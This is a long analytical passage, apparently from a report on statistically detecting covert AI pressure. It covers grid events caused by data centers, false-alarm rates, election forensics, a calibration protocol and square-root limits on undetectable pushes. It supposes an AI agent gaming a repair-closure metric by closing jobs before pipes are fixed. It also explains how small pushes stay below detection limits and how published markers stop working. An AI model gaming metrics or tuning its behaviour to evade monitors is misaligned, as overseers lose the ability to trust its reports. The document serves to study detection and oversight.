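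A longer record corrected the error, but it also showed how hard it is to define a baseline. In the data center's first summer, its main rhythm was 0.7 cycles per second. The most common rhythm over the following year was 0.2, and the 0.4 rhythm behind the alarms appeared only after almost a year of operation. An analyst who used any one of these stretches of time as the baseline could have mistaken the next rhythm for outside pressure. The study does not identify the computing work that produced the rhythms, so it can't attribute them to AI.

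In an earlier case, the cause was an equipment fault. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) uses the flow of power between substations to trace an oscillation that lasted two hours to an area with several data centers. In months of records, a slower vibration became less stable before each such episode. The owner of one of the data centers then confirmed that the source was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that protect servers from power cuts.

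The measurements, taken 30 times per second, were only just fast enough. At that rate, an oscillation of 15.3 cycles per second looks identical to one of 14.7, and the researchers could rule out the faster one only because a recorder had happened to save six minutes of the full electrical waveform. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) similarly finds that synchrophasor units work very well for slow oscillations but can misrepresent fast ones.

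### The load loss of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared them correctly. But about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* put the number of data centers at 60.

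Sixty sites left the grid almost together, which might look like coordination. Grid records showed that no utility equipment had disconnected the load, and that 1,260 MW of the loss coincided with the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first. The records could not show why the third dip mattered so much, but NERC learned the reason from the data centers' owners. Some sites had a control scheme that counts voltage dips and switches to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand.

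No site needed to know what the others were doing, because they all followed the same rule and responded to the same trigger. POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an August 2026 commentary by a data-center engineer, blames an industry habit of copying designs from campus to campus. This is a clear example of ambient dependence. It also fails the adaptation criterion, because the scheme responds to the number of dips and would have done the same if its effect on the grid had been ten times worse. The designers did choose the rule for its consequences, but their aim was to keep their own servers running.

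A sudden loss of load after a fault is not unique to data centers either. *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026) lists similar events in Texas, three of which involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in Northern Virginia. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported that 2,970 MW of data-center load switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch. The second switch happened only because the first was so large, which is a problem for a fingerprint regression because it assumes that the effects of different causes add up.

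The size of the event is also slightly uncertain, even with good meters. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which presents preliminary findings with the local utility, reports that PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW and the utility's by 3,869 MW, while the two waves add up to 4,069 MW. It gives the data centers' sensitivity to voltage as the likely cause. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million power sensors, detected the disturbance at 7:56:09 a.m., the same second the line opened. But its account of the cause relies on public reports, which shows that detection can succeed without attribution.

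### Backup power or less computing

Even when engineers know which data center reduced its load, they may not know why. If a site's demand falls from 100 MW to 80 MW, a fifth of its equipment may have switched to batteries, or all of it may still be connected but doing less work. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) proved that in a simplified model these two causes can produce exactly the same voltage and current at the grid connection.

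They solve this by using data on the site's computing workload to predict how much current it would have drawn with everything connected. They then estimate what fraction of that current is still present. A fraction of 1 means that nothing disconnected. Suppose a site drew 100 MW before a disturbance and 60 MW after it, and the workload data imply that it would have drawn 80 MW afterward with everything connected. The fraction is 60/80, or 0.75. Lower workload explains 20 MW of the fall, and disconnection explains the other 20 MW.

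The researchers tested this on simulations of two data-center designs and a cryptocurrency mine. They simulated each event twice with the same grid voltage and workload, but in one run they prevented any equipment from disconnecting. That run gave them the true counterfactual, which they withheld from the method and used to score it.

Using only electrical measurements, the method falsely reported a disconnection in 47–86% of the events without one. All of these errors occurred in events where the workload had fallen by 10–40%. The researchers chose how many such events to include, so the error rate in the field could be much lower. When the method also used workload data, it made no false reports during the disturbances. After the voltage recovered, it made one false report in the 21 events it assessed without a disconnection, and it detected all 55 real disconnections it assessed. However,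 it gave post-recovery estimates for only 76 of the 97 events, partly because it gives no estimate when conditions fall outside its calibration data.

In principle, fast electrical measurements could distinguish equipment disconnecting from a change in computing without workload data, since equipment can disconnect faster than computing changes reach the grid. The available models of what is inside the building are too inaccurate for this, although the equations for the grid are accurate enough. In one simulated site, the best explanation based on workload alone matched the current to within 3% of the amount removed, while the researchers' predictions of a site's current were off by as much as 22% in the cases they tested.

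The workload data also have to be independent of the disconnection. Power measured where it enters the site is useless because it falls whenever equipment disconnects. The prediction then falls too, and the method wrongly shows everything as still connected. Power measured at the output of the UPS avoids this problem because the batteries keep supplying the servers. Comparison pages on Facebook posed a similar problem if the news policy affected them too.

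No one has yet tested the method on field data, and outsiders would struggle to get the data it needs. NERC has asked transmission companies to install recorders at large computing sites, but these usually measure only electrical quantities at the grid connection. Data centers do not yet have to share their event logs, but rules are coming. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

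### Readings and reported performance

Other infrastructure has balances like those of a power grid. If a pumping station delivers 1,000 cubic meters of water and the downstream meters total 900, the other 100 must have leaked, gone into storage or bypassed the meters. A false reading at one point often conflicts with readings elsewhere.

Reported performance has no such check. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent manage its repairs and rewards it for the share of jobs it closes within a week. The share rises from 80% to 98%. The agent may have organized the crews better, or it may have learned to close jobs before the crews fix the pipes. No conservation law connects closed jobs to repaired pipes, so a residual test can't distinguish between these explanations. An investigator would have to inspect a random sample of the pipes, or compare the closed jobs with the water balance to see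 whether leakage had fallen.

Only some data on computing workloads can be checked against physical measurements. Power at the output of an uninterruptible power supply is a physical reading that engineers can compare with other meters in the building. A report that the servers were 70% busy comes from the operator's software, and engineers can't use the grid's equations to confirm it.

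## How often these methods raise false alarms

Nobody knows how often methods for detecting covert AI pressure would raise false alarms. In one of the power-grid cases, the owner of a data center confirmed which equipment was at fault, which showed that the investigators had looked in the right place. Measuring a false-positive rate takes hundreds of such confirmations, and no one has collected them for AI pressure on markets, news feeds or infrastructure.

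### What a set of known answers would contain

A useful collection would cover many markets and feeds, each labeled from a source other than the data under test, such as a vendor's records, a court case or an experiment. In some, an AI system would be exerting pressure of known strength from a known date. The rest would have no such pressure. They would have to include hard cases, because a method that never flags a quiet market might still flag one where a fuel shock or human managers raised prices, where AI agents followed fixed rules, or where lawful firms had always moved together.

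The collection would also have to be large. If a method raises 5 false alarms in 100 clean cases, the 95% interval for its true false alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 clean cases. Power would be harder to measure, because the covert cases that people discover are probably the clumsy ones, and a method tested on them would look better than it is.

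Researchers have measured false alarms in related tasks, mostly by creating cases with nothing to detect. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) assigned fictitious laws to American states. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) simulated elections without fraud.

| What was tested | False alarms | What the number means |
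|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences on fictitious laws (Bertrand and colleagues) | 49% | The intended rate was 5% |
| Second-digit fraud test on simulated clean elections (Deckert and colleagues) | 78% with equal districts, 34% with varied ones | The intended rate was 1% |
| Facebook news against other pages, before the policy on political content (Talaga and colleagues) | 0 of 4 | Four cases can't rule out a true rate of 50% |
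| Test of climate control runs (Li and Li, August 2026) | 5–8%, or about 15% | The higher rate applies when analysts must estimate how much more the models vary than the climate |
| Two detectors of false grid readings (*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*) | 1 and 6 of 90 | Simulated grid, few clean cases |
| Data-center disconnections from electrical data alone (Alalem Albustami and colleagues) | 47–86% | The researchers chose how often the workload fell |
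| Bidders with a common operator, from correlated bids (Xu and colleagues) | About 5% | Some "false" pairs may share an operator that nobody has recorded |

None of these rates applies to detecting AI pressure, but the first two rows show how far a test's actual false-alarm rate can differ from its stated rate.

### Slow drift

Prices, wages and attention change slowly, so this week's value largely repeats last week's. This is called serial correlation, and it means that a long series contains less information than its length suggests. If the correlation between one week and the next is r, and it fades at a steady rate over longer gaps, then n weeks are worth about

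n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent observations for the purpose of estimating the mean.

The Facebook study covers 476 weeks, and Talaga and colleagues estimated r at about 0.985 for the part of weekly reactions that the number of posts did not explain. The approximate formula gives 476 × 0.015/1.985 = 3.6 (an exact calculation gives 4.2), so nine years of weekly data contain about as much information about the mean as four independent observations. An analyst who treated the weeks as independent would calculate a standard error about eleven times too small, and would find a false difference in about 85% of tests of the mean at the 5% level. Talaga and colleagues did allow for the drift when they compared reactions with posting. The policy may also have caused some of the drift, because a lasting drop raises the estimate of r. Estimating r from data that predate the suspected push is therefore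 safer.

Bertrand and colleagues used real wage data to test how often difference-in-differences finds effects of laws that never existed. They took women's wages in 50 states from 1979 to 1999, picked a year at random between 1985 and 1995, and pretended that 25 randomly chosen states had passed a law that year. A test at the 5% level should have found an effect in about 5% of such trials. When applied to individual wages, it found an effect in 67.5% of them. Allowing for shocks that everyone in a state shares in a given year reduced the rate to 44%. In a stricter version, which also drew the states' wage histories at random, the rate was 49%. The false effects averaged about 2% of wages, which would be a sizeable effect for a real law.

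Drift caused the high false-positive rate, which fell to 5% when the fictitious laws switched on and off in random years. The rate rose with longer records because the test assumed that each extra year was independent evidence. It was 8% with five years of data, 20% with eleven and 49% with twenty-one.

Estimating the correlation between neighboring years and adjusting for it still left a false-alarm rate of 24%, partly because short series make the correlation look weaker than it is. Cruder methods worked better. One is to reduce each state's record to two averages, before and after the law, which removes the misleading extra observations. Another, which Bertrand and colleagues recommend for samples of any size, is to compare the real law's estimated effect with the effects of many placebo laws. The real effect is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of the placebo effects,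 regardless of how the data drift.

The researchers also planted a real effect by raising wages 2% in the states with a fictitious law. The standard test found an effect in 66% of these trials, but it also found one in 49% of trials where none had been planted, so much of its apparent power came from its high false alarm rate. In artificial data with strong drift, a test that used the correct correlations detected a 2% effect only 32.5% of the time.

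### Searching many series and dates

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm on a clean series. An analyst can easily run twenty tests by trying four metrics with each of five start dates.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme on a clean series) must be below 0.25% instead of 5% to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes each test much less likely to detect a real push. If a single test would detect a push 80% of the time, the corrected test detects it 41% of the time with twenty tests and about 10% of the time with a thousand.

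The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit that rises with its rank. With five tests and a target of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three pass, whereas only the first passes Bonferroni's limit of 0.01. The guarantee is weaker, because on average up to 5% of the alarms may be false. It also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err together in fairly simple ways.

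Tests on overlapping data, such as the same index with start dates a month apart, nearly repeat one another, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. Talaga and colleagues recovered some of the lost power by using a correction that accounts for how the estimates vary together.

All of these corrections require the analyst to know how many tests there were, which is difficult when one result shapes the next test. In *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024), a combined test of the votes for five leading candidates flagged one polling precinct as fraudulent but cleared another, number 212. The researchers suspected a more complex scheme there and tuned the test, which then flagged precinct 212 at a level of 6.2 in 100,000. They may well be right about the precinct, but such a figure is valid only if it allows for every other adjustment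 they might have tried.

### When real pressure is rare

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 price series and AI systems are pushing 1% of them. Its test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The test flags 80 of the 100 pushed series and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 14% of the 575 alarms are correct.

For 90% of alarms to be right, there can be only about 9 false alarms alongside the 80 true ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. The regulator can reach that rate by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the same test would then find only about 30 of the 100 pushed series, so false alarms must be rarer still to keep 90% of alarms right. The test reaches 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.02% and a power of 18%, which gives 18 true alarms, 2 false ones and 82 missed pushed series. Keeping the power at 80% with a false-positive rate of 0.09% would require pressure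 about one and a half times as strong, or a little more than twice as much independent data.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If the regulator runs a different test with the same error rates on the 575 flagged series, 64 true alarms and about 25 false ones remain, so 72% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but a fuel shock that causes a false alarm in a test of price levels may well cause one in a test of margins too.

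How often an alarm is correct depends as much on the share of series that AI systems are pushing as on the test, and nobody knows that share. If it were 10%, 64% of the original test's alarms would be correct. If it were 0.1%, under 2% would be. A test as bad as the standard one in the fictitious-law experiment would hardly be worth running, because if AI systems were pushing 1% of the series, 1.3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 1% if series were picked at random.

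### A wrong model of ordinary variability

The false alarm rate of a strict threshold depends on how often very large changes happen by chance, which is the hardest thing to learn from a short record. If changes in clean series follow a normal distribution, 0.09% of them exceed 3.32 standard deviations. Market returns often have more extreme values, and a common way to model them is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the changes follow that distribution with the same standard deviation, 1.0% exceed the threshold. The regulator would then get about 103 false alarms instead of 9.

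A placebo test at the usual 5% level would not have revealed this. Under the second distribution, only 4.3% of clean series exceed the 5% threshold, so the method would have seemed to raise slightly fewer false alarms than intended.

An analyst can make mistakes besides getting the shape of the distribution wrong. Climate scientists' intervals were too narrow when they had too few control runs, and lawful bidders on Ethereum already moved together so closely that correlation was of little use in screening for coordination. In both cases, the model of ordinary variability left out some of the variation in the data. Election analysts have had the same problem for two decades.

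### What happened in election forensics

Election forensics is the search for fraud in published vote counts. Its practitioners, like an analyst with only a price index, look for hidden human action in the outcome alone. But they can sometimes check their answer with an audit, which nobody can do for AI pressure in a market. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of audits in 856 American jurisdictions, where the average counting error was a few thousandths of a percent.

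One popular test for election fraud relies on Benford's law, a pattern in many kinds of data in which low digits are more common than high ones. Under the law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%, and its average is 4.187. The test treats a different average in the vote counts as a sign of fraud. When Deckert and colleagues applied it to simulated honest elections with 1,000 districts of equal size, it flagged 80 of 102 sets of vote counts. After they moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner, it flagged 72. With districts of varied size, it flagged 57 of 170 honest sets and 68 of 170 fraudulent ones.

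They also tried it on Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff, which is close to a natural experiment. The election commission added more than a million votes for Viktor Yanukovich in November, the Supreme Court annulled the result, and the same two candidates ran again in December under heavy observation. The second digits of Yanukovich's county totals averaged 4.37 in the fraudulent vote and 4.28 in the rerun. With 755 counties the standard error is about 0.10, so neither average differs significantly from 4.187.

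The political scientist Walter Mebane, who developed the test, objected to both exercises. In Mebane (2011), *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, he argues that the simulation was bound to fail because it drew on normal distributions, whose second digits don't generally follow Benford's law. He adds that no real precinct has 10,000 or 20,000 voters, though many of the simulated ones did, and that county totals are too coarse for a test meant for precincts. These are fair objections to the rates of 78% and 34%. But Mebane concedes the main point, that an average different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, and he says that no reasonable person believes there was massive fraud there. He proposes working out what digits to expect when people vote strategically and looking for departures from that. A blog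 post, *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006), had suggested the more direct approach of running the test on many presumably fair elections and looking at the results.

Mebane later built a more complex model, which uses turnout and the leading candidate's votes in each precinct. Walker and Huseman (2026) report in *His model was built to detect voter fraud* that the model's estimate of potentially fraudulent votes in Pennsylvania in 2024 exceeded Donald Trump's margin of victory, although the estimate from its most conservative version was well below that margin. When the political scientists Michael Alvarez, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith ran the model on simulated data without fraud, it estimated about as much fraud as it had in Pennsylvania.

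Mebane called this "no surprise", because a simulation without fraud may still contain high mobilization or strategic voting, which the model can also flag. He prefers to test it on real elections, and points to cases in France and Mexico where courts or election authorities found serious problems and the model found anomalies. These cases are evidence that the model can detect real problems, but elections with known problems can't be used to measure its false-positive rate. Mebane acknowledges in his own paper on Pennsylvania that most of the flagged votes may be false positives. A detector of AI pressure that flagged every market with high margins and fast price changes would have the same defect, because it would also flag a well-run market in a boom.

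Bolivia's 2019 election shows how a simple trend can lead to the error. President Evo Morales needed a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff. His lead was 7.9 points with 84% of the preliminary count complete, and 10.56 points in the official final result. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover took the late rise as evidence of fraud.

Rosnick and Wu (2022), in *Nickels Before Dimes*, tested their methods on artificial elections without fraud. In one of these, a candidate's share rises evenly from 40% to 60% during the count, only because precincts that favor the candidate report later. If the analyst splits the count halfway through, the candidate averages 45% of the early votes and 55% of the late ones. If the split is five-sixths of the way through, the averages are 48.3% and 58.3%. The difference is ten points wherever the analyst splits the count, so it is not evidence of a change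 specific to the last sixth. Comparing polling stations within the same precinct removed the false jump in this example, though other methods in the paper still produced false alarms.

Escobari and Hoover also reported a jump of about 11 points in Morales's lead once 95% of the tally sheets were in. But Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024), in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, confirmed Rosnick and Wu's finding that results jump at the same point in a 2016 referendum, which Escobari and Hoover had used as their clean comparison. Analysts had already examined three other cutoffs in two reports by the Organization of American States (OAS), which had observed the election. One apparent late surge in the second OAS report came from a sorting error that placed 7:01 p.m. just after 7:01 a.m. In an earlier paper, *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (2022), the same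 three researchers call the general mistake the "early-count mirage", the belief that an early lead will last unless somebody cheats.

Irfan Nooruddin, who did the statistical analysis for the OAS, had replied to a draft of that earlier paper. In *Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election and OAS Statistical Analysis* (2020), Nooruddin maintains that the change in trend still appears under the critics' preferred methods. Nooruddin also maintains that the analysis never alleged fraud and was presented alongside many pages of evidence from observers on the ground. The reply does not discuss the sorting error. If Nooruddin is right about the trend, the reply supports the detection of a change but does not attribute that change to fraud. The public debate did not distinguish detection from attribution, and Morales resigned within weeks of the election, amid protests over alleged fraud.

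Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, found that every supposed anomaly in the statistical claims they examined about the 2020 American election either did not exist or could easily have occurred in a fair election. Claims about AI pressure can be checked equally well in the same two ways, by testing whether the anomaly exists and whether it could easily have occurred without that pressure.

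Tests built around a particular way of cheating seem to raise fewer false alarms. Mebane notes that Russian precincts reported turnout of exactly 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% suspiciously often, which could happen if officials picked a target and filled in the numbers to match. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (2014) calls an excess of whole percentages "irrefutable" evidence of falsification, but acknowledges that the method can't measure the total effect of falsification because many dishonest polling stations don't report whole percentages. A test for AI pressure could similarly look for a quirk that only one piece of software produces. It might raise few false alarms, but it would miss any agent without the quirk.

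### A protocol for calibration

Until someone assembles a set of known answers, an analyst has to build a substitute for each application. Building one for the rental index could take five steps.

1. Register a plan before looking at the results. It should name the outcome, the direction of the suspected push, the comparison cities, the dates, the threshold and the number of tests. A time-stamped copy with a third party keeps the analyst from moving a cutoff later. Where the plan turns out to be unworkable, the analyst can depart from it, but should report both versions.

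2. Run the whole method on placebo dates from before any firm had pricing agents. The data should end before the real rollout, and the windows should be as long as in the real test. The largest false effect then serves as a floor, like the 2.9 points in Lee's word sets. With only ten separate two-year windows, this step alone can't establish a false-positive rate much below 10%.

3. Run it on placebo units, meaning cities or products where nobody used agents. The analyst ranks the real estimate among the placebo estimates. With 19 placebo cities, the strongest possible result is first out of 20, or a p-value of 5%. Reaching 0.09% takes more than 1,100. The cities' fluctuations also have to be independent of one another.

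4. Plant effects of known size in the clean data. The analyst adds 1%, 2% and 4% to some of the placebo series, sometimes as a jump and sometimes as a slow ramp, and counts how often the method finds them. This gives the power for each size and shape, and the coverage of the method's intervals. The figures will be somewhat optimistic about real pressure, since rivals and customers don't respond to an effect that exists only in a spreadsheet.

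5. Fix the method, then measure its error rates on placebo series that played no part in tuning it. The result should give the number of clean cases as well as the rate. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.09%, an analyst needs about 3,300 independent clean series without a single false alarm. And if those series come from calm years, the rate applies to calm years. A method calibrated from 2012 to 2019 has never met a pandemic.

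## Pressure that is too small to see or that changes when watched

People and AI systems, unlike greenhouse gases, may behave differently when someone is watching, so an error rate calibrated on past data may not hold for them.

American air pollution shows how behavior can change when it is watched. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare measured days with the others. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on measured days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to over 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor on the six-day schedule was shut down. Local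 governments may have played a part, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on measured days.

An analyst with only the ground monitors would have underestimated the pollution, and more years of data from them would not have corrected the estimate. The satellite revealed the error because it did not follow the monitors' six-day schedule. Its data also provided evidence of a motive, because hardly anything else that affects air quality runs on a six-day cycle.

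### The smallest push an analyst can find

Even a push that never reacts to anything can be too small to find. Suppose an analyst has n independent observations, each with standard deviation s, and a constant push raises all of them by d. The average of the observations has a standard error of s/√n. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the baseline. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the push has to lift the expected average another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The smallest push that the test reliably finds is therefore

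d = (1.645 + 0.842) × s/√n, or about 2.5 s/√n.

The total push over all n observations is n times this, or about 2.5 s√n, which is 249 s over 10,000 observations and 2,490 s over a million. With a hundred times as much data, the test can detect an average push one-tenth as large, but the total push that can stay below the limit grows tenfold.

Suppose rental prices typically differ by €20 from what the analyst expects. With 10,000 rentals, the limit is €0.50 per rental, or about €5,000 in total. With a million rentals, the limit is €0.05 per rental, or about €50,000 in total. An analyst who finds nothing has ruled out only pushes above the limit, and should report the limit with the result.

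The chance of detection falls gradually below the limit, and a push half as large still sets off the alarm 34% of the time. The limit is higher when the analyst can accept fewer false alarms. At the false-positive rate of 0.09% that the regulator with 10,000 price series needed, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to about 4.

### The square-root law

A similar square-root limit applies to hidden radio messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, a receiver and a warden who takes n noisy readings to tell whether anyone is transmitting. It proves that the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while the warden does little better than guess. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, with enough readings either the warden is almost certain to detect the transmission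 or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from one reading to the next and constant in strength. It also assumes that the warden only listens, that the sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and that the sender knows a minimum level for the warden's noise. If the sender doesn't know that minimum, the number of bits has to grow more slowly than √n.

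Both results contain a square root because of how evidence accumulates. Relative entropy measures how easily a test can tell two distributions apart. For a small change of size δ, it is proportional to δ², and it adds up across independent observations, so n observations provide evidence proportional to nδ². The evidence stays constant as n grows only if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Despite the resemblance, the law Bash and colleagues proved is not a theorem about markets. It limits the number of bits sent and the power of a signal that averages zero, whereas a push on prices has an average above zero and needs no receiver.

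Research on detecting AI-written text is a closer match. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that detection needs on the order of 1/δ² samples, where δ is the total variation distance between human and AI text, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. With one sample and δ = 0.1, even the best detector would rank an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human text only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With enough samples, it would almost always be right.

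But *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that this result assumes independent samples and requires the analyst to know both distributions. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) adds that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that its error won't necessarily approach zero without further assumptions about how the two kinds of text differ.

### Why real data can be worse

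Observations in a market are rarely independent. If every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

s² × [(1 − r)/n + r].

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not. This is the same problem that ambient dependence caused in screening Ethereum bidders. Even a correlation of 0.01 changes the limit drastically:

| Observations | Smallest average push, independent data | Total push | Smallest average push, correlation of 0.01 | Total push |
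|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.249 s | 25 s | 0.351 s | 35 s |
| 10,000 | 0.0249 s | 249 s | 0.250 s | 2,500 s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00249 s | 2,490 s | 0.249 s | 249,000 s |

With correlated data, the detection limit stops falling at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The total push that can go undetected then grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

Radio engineers call a related limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) wall. In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, Tandra and Sahai (2008) showed that a detector whose noise model is slightly uncertain cannot reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long it observes. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain recordings, puts the wall at an SNR of ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ measures the uncertainty about the noise. If the true noise power could be anywhere from 1/1.1 to 1.1 times its nominal value, ρ is 1.1 and the wall is 1.1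 − 0.91 = 0.19. A signal of that strength added to the weakest possible noise gives a total power of 0.91 + 0.19 = 1.1, the same as the strongest possible noise alone. More readings would make the measurement of total power more precise but could not show whether it included a signal.

The square-root law has the same weak point. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, let the warden subtract everything predictable before testing what remains. They recover the law only when the warden knows the variance of the remainder, and they exclude fixed uncertainty about it. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) reports that earlier work found such uncertainty can make the law fail and allow a constant rate of hidden transmission. It objects that this earlier work considered only the worst case for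 the warden, and it gets significantly different results by accounting for how likely each noise level is.

The work of Ahmadi and colleagues also suggests that analysts can lower the detection limit by improving their predictions. In their model, the limit depends on the variance of the warden's own noise plus that of the error left over from the subtraction. If rental prices vary by €12 for reasons nobody could predict, and errors in the analyst's model of fuel and demand add another €16, then s is √(12² + 16²) = €20. A perfect model would reduce s to €12 and the detection limit by 40%, which would otherwise take almost three times as much data.

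### Why real data can be better

An agent that pursues higher margins may change several things at once, such as daily rates, fees, deposits and insurance prices. Suppose it pushes each by 1.5 standard errors. A test of one alone would detect the push only 44% of the time. If the four fluctuate independently, their average has half the standard error, so the push on the average is 3 standard errors and a test of the average would detect it 91% of the time.

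The advantage shrinks if the outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined test detects the push 60% of the time. The analyst also has to specify the outcomes and their directions in advance, since trying many combinations would bring back the problem of multiple tests.

### Markers that fade

In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that ChatGPT overuses. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted such words in the abstracts of 1.29 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words became less frequent from April 2024, just after researchers pointed them out. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept rising.

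Geng and Trotta think that authors learned which words looked suspicious and avoided them. The paper that singled out "significant" had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers that listed rarer words, so fewer authors would have known to avoid it. The word is also too common to arouse much suspicion. If Geng and Trotta are right, people editing their own texts are enough to explain the fall in words like "delve", and no AI system had to detect that anyone was looking for them.

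Another explanation is that the models changed. Geng and Trotta reject the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 as the main cause because the fall had started too early. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 14,262 papers from a human-computer interaction conference, favors model changes as the explanation. The frequency of "delve" per 10,000 words rose from 0.07 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Of 17 marker words, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only 6 were still at double their old level in 2026. The study argues that authors avoiding known markers would have dropped all of them, but this argument is weak because authors might avoid only the most famous ones.

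Direct tests of models are better evidence. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate", and Lee found similar differences between older and newer models in Korean. Authors may well have started the decline and newer models continued it. Word counts alone can't show how much each contributed.

The decline extends beyond a few well-known words in at least one field. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, reports that marker words as a group became less frequent during 2025, although the length of abstracts and the mix of sources hardly changed. But not every marker declined. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that "delve" fell from 0.3% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from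 8.9% to 11.6%.

A drop in how often AI-assisted papers use marker words can be mistaken for a drop in AI use. Suppose marker words are 50% more frequent than expected across a whole field. If assisted papers use them at 3.5 times the ordinary rate, 20% of papers are assisted, because 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If assisted papers use them at only 1.5 times the ordinary rate, all of the papers are assisted. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates that the rate in assisted astronomy papers fell from 3.5 times the ordinary rate in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026, while the share of papers that were assisted rose from 20% in 2024 to 87% in the first half of 2026.

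Saad and Ting could separate the two trends by using papers from 392 authors or teams who had disclosed that they used a language model. They measured the marker words in these papers separately for each quarter instead of relying on a fixed ratio. They also tested the method on artificial data with a known share of assisted papers. When the marker was as weak as in 2026, estimates made without the disclosed papers varied widely. With those papers, the average estimate was within six percentage points of the true share when that share was 15% or more.

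The method assumes that authors who disclose AI use write like those who use it without disclosing it. If papers with disclosed use contained twice as many marker words as those with undisclosed use, the estimate for 2025 would rise from 54% to 76%. Firms that announce their pricing software would pose the same problem in a market.

### Should analysts publish what they look for?

The decline in the use of "delve" is the best argument for keeping markers secret. If a marker becomes useless within months of publication, the investigator who published it loses a detection tool and may get only a paper in return. The air pollution case also shows that people can exploit a published monitoring schedule.

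But outsiders can't check a secret test. They can't run it on markets without AI to measure its false-positive rate, and a flagged firm can't show that a fuel shock would have triggered the test too. Outside checks have mattered in election forensics, where researchers found errors that the original analysts had missed. Lee released the code, the word counts and a dictionary of affected expressions, so anyone can repeat the placebo tests. Secrecy also doesn't help when a marker disappears because developers have released a new model.

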